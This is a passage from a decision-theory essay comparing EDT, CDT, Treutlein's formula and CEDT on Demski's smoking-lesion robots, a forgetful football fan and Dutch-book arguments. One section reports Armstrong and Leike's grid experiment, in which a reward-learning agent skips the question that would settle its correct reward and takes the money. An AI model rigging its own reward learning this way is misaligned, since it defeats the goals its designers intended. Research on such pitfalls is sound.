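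This is persuasive about the feeling, but Treutlein's EDT robot relies instead on the supposition that it takes the sword, together with its knowledge of who takes swords. EDT and CDT disagree precisely about whether an agent may treat her own act as evidence in this way, so ruling it out as a side channel assumes CDT's answer. The defender of CDT must hold that a choice should be judged by what the agent believed before she supposed any act. That position is consistent, and it supports smoking in Demski's case and abstaining in Treutlein's. But holding it means giving up the argument from results, because good people who follow it never get the 10 they could have had.

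Treutlein has to assume that good people take the sword and that everyone knows it. Good people take the sword because doing so is a sign of goodness, which it is because good people take it. If nobody has touched the sword yet, the first person to reason this way relies on a pattern that doesn't exist.

The corrected payoff also makes the inference look more dangerous. Suppose all good people take the sword and evil people take it only by exploring, one time in 500. An evil person who follows EDT then reasons that if she took it, she would almost certainly be good. She values taking it at about −0.2, when she would really lose 100. She doesn't take it, but a small error in her arithmetic would be enough to make her do so. With Treutlein's original payoffs, non-smoke-lovers weren't in this danger, because they lost 100 by smoking whichever type they thought they were.

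Demski called Treutlein's variant an excellent example. He thought an agent should be able to reject the idea that its acts control its utility function, as CDT agents do, and still use the information those acts carry, as EDT agents do. He later wrote that the example and other considerations had almost led him to give up on CDT.

### The football fan who forgets her team

Demski then found a case that doesn't need a population of like-minded agents. An absent-minded football fan always forgets which team is her favorite. She knows that when she buys sports merchandise, she almost always buys her favorite team's, on impulse. She loves having her own team's things and hates having another team's. She is now looking at mugs for several teams and has to decide whether to buy one.

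Suppose there are four mugs, the right one is worth +10 to her and a wrong one −10, and 95 percent of her purchases are for the right team. EDT values any given mug by supposing that she buys it, and CDT by imagining the purchase as an intervention:

V(buy this mug) = 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9

U(buy this mug) = 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5

Buying nothing is worth 0. The EDT fan buys a mug, and the CDT fan goes home without one.

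The EDT fan values all four mugs at 9, so Demski breaks the tie by adding a tiny bonus to the calculated value of any purchase for her favorite team. Her purchases are then nearly always right, as the story requires. The bonus makes no difference under CDT, because it can't raise −5 above 0.

The sword reply is harder to defend here because the fan has a track record. It is strange to tell someone who has picked the right team 19 times out of 20 that each mug is probably the wrong one. A CDT fan's record is less secure, though, because she buys only by accident. If chance also determines which mug she buys, she is right one time in four. The 95 percent holds for her only if her favorite team still influences which mug she buys by accident.

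CDT can also avoid the problem if the fan can choose to buy whichever mug she reaches for. Treating that choice as an intervention preserves the link between her favorite team and the mug, so CDT values that option at 9. The problem comes from having to choose a particular mug by calculation, which breaks the link that made her impulses reliable.

Tom Everitt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out to Demski that CDT fails to use all the available information when it plans. Demski's own diagnosis is that EDT treats evidence as influence, while CDT discards the evidence along with the influence. Cutting the arrow from the fan's favorite team to her purchase stops her from wrongly thinking that buying a mug will make her a supporter of the team on it, but it also removes the information that she usually buys the right mug. Demski then proposed CEDT, a rule meant to keep this information without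 repeating EDT's mistake.

Everitt's diagnosis fits the fan well, but it fits Treutlein's variant only where smoke-lovers already smoke. It also fits Demski's original case. Nearly every CDT robot that smokes in that case is a smoke-lover, yet each one still puts its chance of destruction at 50 percent when it chooses. This mistake does the robots no harm until a bookmaker offers them bets on the hunter.

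### Selling a CDT robot a ticket

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee her a loss. Many philosophers take vulnerability to one as a sign of irrationality. In 2020 Demski published a general Dutch book argument against CDT agents. It applies to any act a that the agent might perform and whose causal expectation, E(U | do(a)), differs from its conditional expectation, E(U | a), which is the utility she expects given the act.

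Just before the choice, a bookmaker sells her a bet that is void unless she does a. If she does a, the bet pays the difference between the utility that CDT expected from a and the utility she actually gets, with the sign chosen so that her conditional expectation makes the bet favorable. Before the choice it is worth

P(a) × |E(U | do(a)) − E(U | a)|

to her, and she will pay any price below that. At the moment of choice, the bookmaker offers to buy it back for half of what she paid. She is now evaluating acts as interventions. If she does a, she expects exactly E(U | do(a)), so the difference is zero on average. If she does anything else, the bet is void. The bet is worth nothing to her in either case, so she sells it and has lost half the price.

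Demski doesn't apply this to his robots, but it is easy to do so. Suppose they all follow CDT and have the payoffs of the original case. Half of them will smoke, and nearly all of those are smoke-lovers, so P(destroyed | smoke) is close to 1 while P(destroyed | do(smoke)) is 0.5. The robots have no beliefs about their own utilities, so it is simpler to bet on who is on the hunter's list. The holder of a ticket gains 5 if the robot smokes and is on the list, and loses 5 if it smokes and is not. The ticket is void if the robot abstains. The bookmaker settles in utility before the hunter arrives.

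Before it chooses whether to smoke, a robot thinks it has an even chance of smoking and that, if it does, the ticket will almost certainly pay 5. The robot therefore values the ticket at about 2.5, and the bookmaker sells it for 2. CDT gives the same valuation, because treating the purchase as an intervention cuts only the arrows into the purchase and leaves the arrow from the robot's type to its smoking.

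The robot then chooses whether to smoke, and with the same act it can sell the ticket back for 1. Leaving aside the 2 it has already paid, it calculates:

| | Keep the ticket | Sell it for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −40 | −39 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −50 | −49 |
| Non-smoke-lover smokes | −51 | −50 |
| Non-smoke-lover abstains | −50 | −49 |

Smoke-lovers smoke, non-smoke-lovers abstain, and both sell. Every robot is down 1. The ticket that the smoke-lovers sold for 1 was certain to pay them 5.

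The bookmaker doesn't need to know anything that the robots don't. He sets his prices from their own probabilities and makes the same offers to both types. A robot can't defend its trades by claiming that it learned something between the two offers, because, as Demski replies, it observes nothing new between them. Demski adds that even if it did, an agent who will want to sell a bet at a loss whatever she learns should not have bought it.

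Some other objections to the argument have less force for these robots than for most agents. One is that an agent who knows her decision procedure can work out what she will do, so every other act has probability zero and a bet on it is worthless. Demski accepts that the argument doesn't apply to acts the agent is sure she won't perform, but a robot that doesn't know its utility function can't work out whether it will smoke. A commenter objected that the argument also fails if an act has a positive probability only because the agent explores, since she then never really chooses between doing it with the bet and doing it without. But the robots' uncertainty about smoking comes mainly from not knowing their type, and half of them choose to smoke.

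### The robot that sees the second offer coming

The main objection is that a robot with foresight would refuse the ticket. It knows how it will calculate when it chooses, so it can predict that if it buys the ticket for 2, it will sell it for 1. Buying therefore has the foreseeable effect of losing 1, and CDT evaluates acts by their effects. In this version of the argument, the second offer is only an offer to buy the ticket back, so a robot that never bought one is safe. A CDT robot can accept and act on Demski's remark that nobody should buy a bet she will predictably resell at a loss.

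However, foresight makes the robot turn down a good bet because it can't trust itself to keep the ticket. If it could bind itself to keep the ticket and decide about smoking later, it would expect to gain 0.5 from the purchase. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses difficulties of this kind in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a commentary on a book by Arif Ahmed. The simplest argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle for single acts supports a similar one for sequences of acts, which CDT appears to violate. Schwarz also considers the principle that if it is rational to choose a plan, it is rational to carry it out, and finds that an attractive form of CDT violates this in a variant of one of Ahmed's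 cases. A defender of CDT who relies on foresight has to accept results like these.

Demski's earlier version of the argument, *Dutch-Booking CDT*, answers the objection by reversing the order of the bets. The agent makes the first bet together with her act, and the bookmaker offers the second immediately afterwards, whether or not she took the first. Demski's example is Death in Damascus, in which the agent must choose whether to stay or run, and Death is waiting where he predicted she would go. A CDT agent who chooses each with 50 percent probability gives herself an even chance of escaping while she decides. She can add a side bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if she survives, from which she expects to gain 0.5. Once she has acted, she no longer expects to survive, so she accepts 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if she does. The two payments of 3 cancel, and she loses 0.5 whatever happens.

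She may foresee all this and still take the first deal. Refusing it wouldn't spare her the second, and the first still looks like a gain of 0.5. She would do better still if she could stop herself from taking the second deal, but Demski assumes she can't.

The CDT robots have the same problem. A smoke-lover that is about to smoke will pay 1 for a bet that returns 3 if the hunter spares it, because it thinks it has a one-half chance of being spared. After smoking, it realizes that it is almost certainly a smoke-lover, so it sells the bet for 0.5. The non-smoke-lovers lose the same amount on the opposite bet, that the hunter will destroy them.

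A smoke-lover that took only the second deal would be 0.5 better off, since the hunter never spares it and it never has to pay. The whole loss comes from the first bet, which the robot valued at the moment of choice. One bet is therefore enough to take money from it, with no later offer to foresee. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) make a similar case in a journal article, *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. In the first of their two scenarios, an agent who follows CDT loses money in expectation on a single choice. The second extends this to a Dutch book over time.

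A defender of CDT can still give the sword reply, that the robot made a fair bet on the beliefs it had when it chose. The reply is harder to accept here, because the robot knew before it chose that nearly every robot that smokes is on the list. It sets this knowledge aside only while it is choosing, and as soon as it has smoked, it concludes that it is probably on the list.

Adding bets to a problem can also change what the agent does, and then the bets no longer show anything about the original choice. A commenter on *Dutch-Booking CDT* raised this with an agent that slightly prefers the left of two paths and would probably take the right one only if a cosmic ray had scrambled its calculation. If a bet were large enough to make it go right, going right would no longer be a sign of damage. Demski answered by shrinking the bets until the agent lost only 0.9 millionths of a unit. The difficulty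 doesn't arise with the robots, because each bet adds the same amount to smoking as to abstaining.

### Bringing the two expectations together

Demski takes his 2020 argument to support the claim that an agent's causal and conditional expectations should agree, at least for acts she might actually perform, and not the stronger claim that EDT is better than CDT. For the robots, much depends on how these expectations are made to agree.

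One way to protect the CDT robots from the bookmaker is to replace their causal probabilities with the conditional ones. They would then calculate as EDT robots do, and the smoke-lovers would again abstain almost all the time. Each smoke-lover would give up 10 by not smoking, far more than the bookmaker took from them.

Some philosophers, as Schwarz explains in *A dutch book against CDT?*, hold that a deliberating agent should regard her acts as evidentially independent of the past. A robot's type and the hunter's list are both in the past, so an EDT robot that took this view would put its chance of destruction at 50 percent whatever act it considered. It would smoke in Demski's case and abstain in Treutlein's, just as CDT robots do. It would also lose money to the bookmaker, because it would value the ticket at 2.5 before deliberating, when it has no reason to ignore the link between smoking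 and the list, and at nothing while deliberating.

The robots could also learn their type. A robot that knows it is a smoke-lover knows that the hunter will come whether or not it smokes, so its causal and conditional expectations agree without any change to its decision theory. It smokes in both Demski's case and Treutlein's, and the bookmaker can't sell it a ticket and later buy it back for less.

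## The reply that the robots compute expected utility inconsistently

In his comment on *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Treutlein also writes that he thinks the robots apply the expected utility formula inconsistently. In his view, an agent that applied it properly would not face a Newcomb-like problem. This suggests a way to fix the robots while leaving them ignorant of their type.

### A utility from the wrong robot

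Suppose that smoking carries no information about a robot's type. A smoke-lover then calculates:

V(smoke) = 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40

A smoke-lover enters +10 as its utility for smoking when the hunter spares it. But the hunter spares only non-smoke-lovers, so if he spared this robot, smoking would be worth −1 to it. Non-smoke-lovers make the reverse mistake. They enter −101 for smoking when the hunter destroys them, although any robot he destroys likes smoking and would assign that outcome −90.

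Treutlein writes that the robots "fail to condition two factors of the same product on the same knowledge". One module computes the probability in each product without information about the robot's type, and another computes the utility as if the type were given. Because the two types use different utilities, they can act differently, and their acts then give them what Treutlein calls "back-handed" information about their own utility functions.

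People sometimes judge a possibility by values they would lack in it. A woman who could take a drug that would end her love of music can count the loss by the love she has now, even though she wouldn't miss music afterwards. A defender of the robots' arithmetic might say that a smoke-lover does the same when it scores a non-smoke-lover's cigarette at +10. But the woman knows what she values when she chooses, and the drug would change only her later values. The robot's two possibilities differ in what it values while it is choosing, and its decision module takes one of them as settled even though its epistemic module gives them even odds.

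Demski built the mismatch into the robots on purpose, so the dispute is over whether their losses count against EDT. They do if EDT only tells an agent to maximize the expected value of its true utility function, conditional on its act. If EDT also requires the probabilities and utilities to come from the same state of knowledge, the robots aren't following it.

### Averaging over both types

The robots could become consistent in two ways. Their probabilities could take in what their utilities already reflect, so that a smoke-lover puts its chance of being a smoke-lover at 1. That is the tickle defense, and Demski has ruled it out. Or their utilities could become as uncertain as their probabilities, which is what Treutlein proposes:

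E[U | a] = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | a) · E[Uᵢ | a, Sᵢ]

Here S₁ means that the robot is a smoke-lover and S₂ that it is not, and U₁ and U₂ are the utility functions of the two types. P(Sᵢ | a) is the probability that a robot is of type i, given that it does a. E[Uᵢ | a, Sᵢ] is the utility that a robot of type i can expect from doing a, by its own standards. (Treutlein's notation leaves Sᵢ out of that last condition, but it has to be there for these robots, since their type determines what the hunter does.)

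Treutlein doesn't work this out for Demski's payoffs, but it is easy to do. With equal numbers of the two types, and an act that carries no evidence:

E[U | smoke] = 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5

E[U | abstain] = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50

A smoke-lover and a non-smoke-lover now get the same two totals, so they make the same choice, and both smoke. Since they act alike, smoking is no evidence of a robot's type, just as the calculation assumed, and neither robot has a reason to abstain to avoid bad news.

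If n is the share of smoke-lovers, smoking gains 10 with probability n and loses 1 with probability 1 − n, so the robots smoke whenever n is greater than 1/11. Below that they all abstain, and each smoke-lover misses out on 10. CDT smoke-lovers would smoke no matter how rare they were.

With equal numbers and very little exploration, the robots end up as follows, each by its own utility function:

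| | Smoke-lover | Non-smoke-lover | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT as Demski's robots use it | −100 | 0 | −50 |
| EDT with Treutlein's formula | −90 | −1 | −45.5 |
| CDT | −90 | 0 | −45 |

The repair recovers nearly everything the smoke-lovers lost, but it makes the non-smoke-lovers smoke a cigarette they don't want. It also makes the robots react sensibly to the hunter's list. Demski's smoke-lovers would smoke whether or not they found their number on it. A repaired robot would smoke if it found its number and abstain if it didn't. It would give up to 0.5 to look, because half the time looking would save it from smoking a useless cigarette.

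The formula does less well in Treutlein's own variant. There the total for smoking is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45, so every robot abstains, and the smoke-lovers lose the 10 that Treutlein credited to EDT. His EDT smoke-lovers got it because choosing to smoke proved that they were smoke-lovers. Once both types use the same formula, non-smoke-lovers have the same reason to smoke, and if they acted on it, smoking would no longer prove a robot's type. An evidentialist who uses the formula to answer Demski therefore has to give up EDT's advantage in the variant.

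### What is left of being a smoke-lover

A repaired robot takes both utility functions from the payoff table, which every robot knows, and weights them by its beliefs about which one it has, without ever consulting its own utility function. In Demski's case, a smoke-lover is a robot whose decision module adds 10 for smoking. If no decision module does this any more, it is unclear what distinguishes smoke-lovers from the other robots.

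The natural answer is that smoking would benefit one type of robot and not the other. A robot's type is then an ordinary fact about it, like a person's taste in food. Someone who has never eaten oysters doesn't know whether she would like them, but she can weigh the chance that she would against the price of a plate. Her taste affects whether she will enjoy the meal, but not whether she orders it. The repaired robot's type likewise doesn't influence its choice, so its problem no longer contains anything that corresponds to the lesion.

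So the formula describes a different agent from Demski's, one whose beliefs explicitly include uncertainty about what it values. Researchers study agents like this in assistance games, where a machine must learn a person's preferences in order to serve them. Demski's later essay *coherent care* uses a similar representation, with a random variable that stands for what an agent might care about. An agent can behave as if it had different utility functions at different times because its beliefs about that variable change.

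The tickle defense applies again when agents are explicitly uncertain about their utility function. Two assistants that serve people with different tastes but have seen the same evidence about them will act in the same way. If their evidence differs, their acts may differ too, but each assistant knows what it has seen and can condition on it before it considers any act. Its evidence therefore screens off its act from the tastes of the person it serves, whereas Demski's robots have no such evidence to condition on.

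This is a good reason to build the uncertain agent rather than the ignorant one. It is weaker as a defense of EDT, because Demski had already acknowledged that the remedy might be to avoid utility-ignorance, and Treutlein's formula is one way to do that.

### Adding up two robots' utilities

Many utility functions can represent the same preferences. If you multiply all of an agent's utilities by 20, or add 100 to each of them, its preferences among acts stay the same. The choice among these functions makes no difference if the agent uses one function throughout. But Treutlein's formula adds numbers from two functions, so the answer can depend on which representation of each we choose.

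Multiply the non-smoke-lovers' utilities by 20. Smoking now costs them 20 and destruction 2,000, but they would still make all the same choices if they knew their type. The formula gives:

E[U | smoke] = 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−20) = −55

E[U | abstain] = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50

All the robots now abstain. With equal numbers of the two types, any multiplier above 10 has this effect.

Demski's numbers suggest a common scale, since both types put destruction at −100 and surviving without smoking at 0. If we stipulate that these outcomes matter equally to both types, the verdict of −45.5 against −50 follows. But the robots' preferences don't establish that assumption, and Demski didn't need it, because each of his robots scores every outcome with its own function.

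The difficulty is smaller for an agent like the oyster eater. If smoking gives some robots a pleasant experience and others none, a single utility function over experiences and expenses can cover both types. The difficulty is greater when the agent is uncertain about what is worth having at all, because it then needs a standard outside both of the utility functions it is comparing.

### When smoke-lovers still smoke more

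Treutlein says that no Newcomb-like problem arises because the robots' acts give them no information about their own utility functions. That is true only if a robot's type can't affect its behavior by any route outside the calculation. His formula still contains P(Sᵢ | a), the probability of each type given the act, so an EDT robot will take into account any correlation between type and act.

Exploration could supply one. Suppose that every robot uses the repaired formula but smoke-lovers explore 1.5 times as often as non-smoke-lovers. Start with a population in which nobody chooses to smoke. In 20,000 robots, there might be 30 smoke-lovers and 20 non-smoke-lovers that smoke by exploring, so P(S₁ | smoke) is 0.6, while P(S₁ | abstain) stays close to 0.5:

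E[U | smoke] = 0.6 × (−90) + 0.4 × (−1) = −54.4

E[U | abstain] ≈ 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50

After the repair, the robots still abstain and the smoke-lovers still lose 10 each. Smoking is the better choice only if fewer than about 55 percent (49/89) of smokers are smoke-lovers. Smoke-lovers need to explore only about 1.23 times as often as the other robots to exceed that share. If only one robot in five is a smoke-lover, 1.09 times as often is enough.

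This pattern is more fragile than Demski's equilibrium. If another 30 robots of each type smoked on purpose, the share of smoke-lovers among smokers would fall to 60 in 110, or 54.5 percent. Smoking would then look slightly better than abstaining to both types, and the other robots would start smoking too. When nearly every robot smokes, a smoker is about equally likely to be of either type, and its expected utility is about −45.5. A few more exploratory smokers of one type would not change this enough to stop the smoking. Repaired robots can therefore settle into smoking or abstaining, depending on where they start.

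The common scale also matters because the repaired robot's choice depends on where we put the zero of each type's utilities. Subtracting 100 from all the non-smoke-lovers' utilities again leaves their preferences unchanged. When the act carried no evidence, this lowered both totals equally and didn't affect the choice. But with P(S₁ | smoke) at 0.6, smoking is now worth 0.6 × (−90) + 0.4 × (−101) = −94.4 and abstaining is worth −100 whichever type the robot is, so the repaired robot smokes. It had abstained because it thought a smoke-lover's life was worse than a non-smoke-lover's, and shifting one scale changes that comparison.

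A CDT robot could adopt the same repair by replacing P(Sᵢ | a) with P(Sᵢ), since no act can change its type. It would calculate expected utilities of −45.5 and −50 on Demski's original scale, however often the smoke-lovers explored. So the two theories still disagree after the inconsistency is removed. They also recommend opposite choices to the football fan who forgets her team. Treutlein's complaint doesn't apply to her, because her calculation scores each mug by the loyalty she would have if that outcome were real. Her favorite team affects her purchases through Demski's tie-breaking bonus, which is outside the calculation.

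### Agents that can influence what they learn

In a related problem in reward learning, the agent's acts affect its goal instead of merely revealing it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while already acting on it. For each possible history of acts and observations, such an agent works out how probable each reward function is given that history, and scores the history with that same function. Its formula has the same form as Treutlein's and is consistent in his sense.

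In one of their experiments, an agent on a small grid stands between some money and a stethoscope. If its correct reward function is the banker's, reaching the money gives a reward of 10. If it is the doctor's, reaching the stethoscope gives a reward of 1. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The agent can ask either parent which career is right, and the answer settles which reward function is correct. Both parents will say "doctor", and the agent already believes this. But the learning rule gives each reward function a probability of 1/2 until the agent has asked.

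Asking the nearer parent and then fetching the stethoscope takes three moves and is worth 0.7. Going straight for the money is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 by the agent's own calculation. Armstrong and colleagues trained the agent by trial and error, and it learned to take the money without asking. Under the doctor's reward function, which they take to be correct, it ended with −0.1, whereas walking directly to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

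The agent avoids asking the question much as Demski's smoke-lovers avoid smoking. It has a better reason than they do, because under its learning rule asking changes which reward function it will use, while smoking doesn't change a robot's type.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" if the agent's choice of policy can shift the reward function it should expect to end up with. They prove that a process is not riggable if it is "uninfluenceable", meaning that the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent merely discovers. They also prove that relabeling the reward functions of any riggable process, by suitably changing their numbers, can make the agent's best policy certain to do worse than some other policy by every reward function it might have. In their simplest illustration, a child will hear "banker" from its mother and "doctor"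 from its father, and asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child asks her anyway, because it would get 10 − 1 as a banker and only 1 as a doctor.

The proof does not guarantee that repaired robots have no reason to avoid smoking, even though their types look uninfluenceable, since the factory settles them before any robot acts. The proof relies on a causal diagram in which the agent's policy and its environment are independent, so that choosing an act is not in itself evidence about the environment. When smoke-lovers explore more than the others, a robot that conditions on its own act violates this assumption. It can still abstain to avoid learning its type, even though it cannot influence that type.

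## Decision rules that use the act as evidence about oneself and then compare causal effects

After Treutlein's variant persuaded him that CDT was also at fault, Demski looked for a rule between CDT and EDT. Under such a rule, an agent supposes that she has chosen some act, updates her beliefs about herself, and then uses those beliefs to compare what each of her options would cause. This lets her learn about herself from her choice without treating it as a way to change what she is.

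### Measuring what an act gains

Demski made his first attempt in his reply to Treutlein. He proposed scoring each act by its gain, the difference between doing it and being stopped from doing it:

gain(a) = E(U | a) − E(U | a, do(not a))

E(U | a) is the expected utility that EDT assigns to act a. To calculate E(U | a, do(not a)), the agent keeps the evidence that she chose a but imagines an intervention that makes her do something else. Bad news about herself lowers both terms, so it doesn't count against the act.

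The rule leads every robot in Demski's original case to do what is best for its type. A smoke-lover that supposes it smokes is almost sure that the hunter will come, so it compares −90 for smoking with −100 for abstaining and finds a gain of 10. If it supposes that it abstains, it thinks the hunter is less likely to come, but abstaining still gives up the 10 it would get from smoking, so the gain is −10. Non-smoke-lovers find a gain of −1 for smoking and 1 for abstaining.

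Treutlein replied that the rule fails in his variant, where smoking is worth +10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter destroys and −90 to one that he spares. Suppose that nearly all smokers are smoke-lovers, and let q be the share of smoke-lovers among the robots that abstain. A smoke-lover calculates:

gain(smoke) ≈ 10 − 0 = 10

gain(abstain) = 0 − [10q − 90(1 − q)] = 90 − 100q

Abstaining scores higher whenever q is below 0.8. With equal numbers of the two types, q is at most about one half, so abstaining scores at least 40. The robot gets this figure by supposing that it abstains, concluding that the hunter may well spare it, and crediting abstaining with the 90 it would then have lost by smoking. But the hunter always comes for a real smoke-lover, so a smoke-lover was never in danger of losing the 90.

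Treutlein compared the gain rule to the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory. In *Gandalf's solution to the Newcomb problem* (2013), Wedgwood uses the probability of each state given the act, as EDT does, but measures each option's utility against a "benchmark" for that state, so that only differences between options within a state count. Schwarz, in *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*, describes the benchmark as the average utility of the options in that state. With two options, an act's score is then half its gain, so smoke-lovers should also abstain under benchmark theory in Treutlein's variant.

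Comparing gains does give the answer most people favor in one of Andy Egan's counterexamples to CDT. Wedgwood wanted to accommodate these counterexamples while staying as close to CDT as possible. In this one, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Suppose he values this at 10, his own death at −100, and not pressing at 0. He thinks he is probably not a psychopath, but hardly anyone but a psychopath would press the button. He is 95 percent likely to be one if he presses it and 5 percent likely if he doesn't. A CDT agent who is almost sure he won't press puts the value of pressing at 0.05 × (−100) + 0.95 × 10 = 4.5, which counts in favor of pressing. To most people this seems a terrible mistake. The gain from pressing is −94.5 and the gain from not pressing is −4.5, so the gain rule favors not pressing.

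Treutlein also suspected that the gain rule could produce circular preferences, a fault Arif Ahmed had found in theories of this kind. Suppose an accurate predictor puts a dollar in one of three boxes. She puts it in box 3 if she expects you to take box 1, in box 1 if she expects you to take box 2, and in box 2 if she expects you to take box 3. If you may take only box 1 or box 2, taking box 1 has a gain of 0, because the dollar is in box 3 and box 2 would have been empty too. Taking box 2 has a gain of −1, because the dollar is in box 1, so you prefer box 1 to box 2. The same reasoning makes you prefer box 2 to box 3 and box 3 to box 1, although whichever box you take will be empty.

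### Acts that still look best once chosen

In Treutlein's variant, the sizes of the gains are misleading, but smoking does have a positive gain. A smoke-lover that has chosen to smoke has good reason to go through with it. Demski's next proposal, causal-evidential decision theory (CEDT), keeps this test and drops the comparison of sizes. An agent may choose a* only if

a* ∈ argmaxₐ E(U | a*, do(a))

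The agent supposes that she has chosen a*, updates on that evidence, and then compares all her acts by their expected causal effects. If a* is among the best, it passes. With only two acts, an act passes exactly when its gain isn't negative.

Demski took the idea from correlated equilibrium in game theory, where an outside source advises each player what to do. The advice is stable if no player, after hearing her own, would rather do something else. Under CEDT, the agent treats her own choice as the advice.

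The table applies the test to a smoke-lover, assuming that nearly all smokers are smoke-lovers and that half of the abstainers are.

| | Smoking is then worth | Abstaining is then worth | Does the choice pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demski's case, supposing it smokes | −90 | −100 | Yes |
| Demski's case, supposing it abstains | −40 | −50 | No |
| Treutlein's variant, supposing it smokes | +10 | 0 | Yes |
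| Treutlein's variant, supposing it abstains | −40 | 0 | Yes |

Non-smoke-lovers lose by smoking in both cases whatever they suppose, so they abstain. In Demski's case, CEDT therefore permits each type only the right choice. In Treutlein's variant, CEDT permits a smoke-lover to smoke or abstain. It permits smoking only because the table is based on a population in which nearly all smokers are smoke-lovers. If smoke-lovers smoked only when they explored, CEDT would permit them only to abstain.

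The football fan who forgets her team has five choices that pass. If she supposes that she has chosen the first of the four mugs, that mug has a 95 percent chance of being the right one and is worth 9. Each of the other three has a less than 2 percent chance and is worth about −9.7. The same holds for every mug, so all four pass. Buying nothing also passes, because it gives her no evidence about her team and leaves each mug worth −5.

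Demski has to assume that whatever process selects among these equilibria selects the one in which she buys the right mug. If the process picked a mug at random, only one purchase in four would be right, her choice would provide no evidence, and buying a mug would no longer pass.

### Choosing among acts that pass

CEDT needs a way to choose when more than one act passes its test, because expecting to make a bad choice can give an agent reason to make it. For example, a smoke-lover in Treutlein's variant that expects to abstain has reason to abstain, and loses 10 by doing so.

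The obvious method is to pick the passing act with the highest expected utility given that it is chosen. In Treutlein's variant, this favors smoking by 10 to 0. Demski found another variant in which the method repeats EDT's error. Suppose smoke-lovers assign −1,000 to being smoke-lovers, and the other payoffs are unchanged. A smoke-lover that supposes it smokes expects 10 − 1,000 = −990. If it supposes it abstains, it thinks it is equally likely to be either type and expects −500. It therefore abstains, because smoking would show that it is a smoke-lover, although it is one either way and would be 10 better off smoking.

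He had also considered choosing by gain, but this brings back Treutlein's objection. The solution he came to favor applies CDT at a higher level, by choosing the passing act that has the best causal effects. If the robot uses the beliefs it had before choosing, the three methods compare as follows:

| Choose the passing act with the highest | Treutlein's variant | Variant with self-hating smoke-lovers |
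|---|---|---|
| Expected utility given that act | Smoke (10 against 0) | Abstain (−500 against −990) |
| Gain | Abstain (40 against 10) | Abstain (40 against 10) |
| Causal expected utility on prior beliefs | Abstain (0 against −40) | Abstain (−500 against −540) |

Smoking is better for every smoke-lover in both variants, but no method selects it in both. Choosing by CDT avoids managing the news, but it also discards the evidence that CEDT was meant to preserve. Before applying CDT, the robot could update on the equilibrium it was going to select, but then CDT would again recommend whichever equilibrium the robot had updated on. Demski concluded that there seemed to be no good general answer.

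### Ratifiability and mixed acts

Demski soon recognized CEDT as the ratifiability condition that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey had proposed decades earlier. Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, quotes Jeffrey's advice to choose for "the person you expect to be when you will have chosen". Jeffrey offered it as a correction to EDT. In Newcomb's problem, someone who has decided to leave the visible $1,000 has excellent evidence that the million is in the closed box. Given that evidence, she would do better to take the $1,000 as well, so only taking both is ratifiable.

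Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, gave the condition a causal form that matches Demski's. He also proposed choosing the ratifiable act with the highest causal expected utility, calculated using the beliefs you had before supposing anything. This rule is the last row of the table above, so smoke-lovers who follow it abstain in Treutlein's variant.

Some problems have no ratifiable act when the agent must choose a definite option. In Death in Damascus, deciding to stay is evidence that Death is waiting in Damascus, so leaving looks better, but deciding to leave makes staying look better. Harper proposes allowing mixed acts, in which the agent sets the probability of each option and lets chance pick one. If Death can foresee the mixture but not its outcome, staying with probability one half is ratifiable. Its expected utility is −50 wherever Death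 goes, if dying has utility −100 and escaping has utility 0.

She may not need a coin. Harper describes an agent, drawn from work by Brian Skyrms, who at first leans towards staying, perhaps with a probability of 0.6. She updates on that inclination, finds that leaving looks better, and shifts back towards leaving. She ends up evenly balanced, and Harper remarks that her reasoning has turned her into a chance device. Whether this helps depends on what the predictor can foresee. Schwarz points out in *Dicing with death* that Ahmed's argument against CDT assumes that Death can't foresee a coin toss but can foresee whatever breaks the tie in an undecided mind.

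Mixed acts can also rescue an agent from a poor ratifiable choice. Harper takes a shell game from Skyrms in which a very good predictor has placed money according to which shell you will pick:

| | Shell 1 | Shell 2 | Shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Predicts shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $100 |
| Predicts shell 3 | $0 | $200 | $20 |

Of the choices that don't involve randomizing, only shell 1 is ratifiable, and it pays ten cents. But you could pick shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3. If the predictor's placements follow the same odds, shells 2 and 3 are each worth about $73 and shell 1 is worth nothing, so the mixture is ratifiable.

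Halpern proved that a ratifiable act always exists if the agent can randomize among acts, randomizing carries no penalty, and choosing a mixture gives no evidence beyond the weighted evidence of the acts in it. The last condition fails if a predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes, red or blue, she expects you to leave, but puts it in the red box if she expects you to randomize. Choosing either box is then evidence that the money is in the other, and randomizing is evidence that taking red would have been better, so no act is ratifiable. Harper regarded problems without a ratifiable act as pathological and was content for CDT to give no advice in them. Halpern doesn't think a penalty for randomizing is pathological, since randomizing takes mental effort, and he doesn't require acts to be ratifiable. He agrees with James Joyce that an agent should do what CDT recommends and accept any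 regret.

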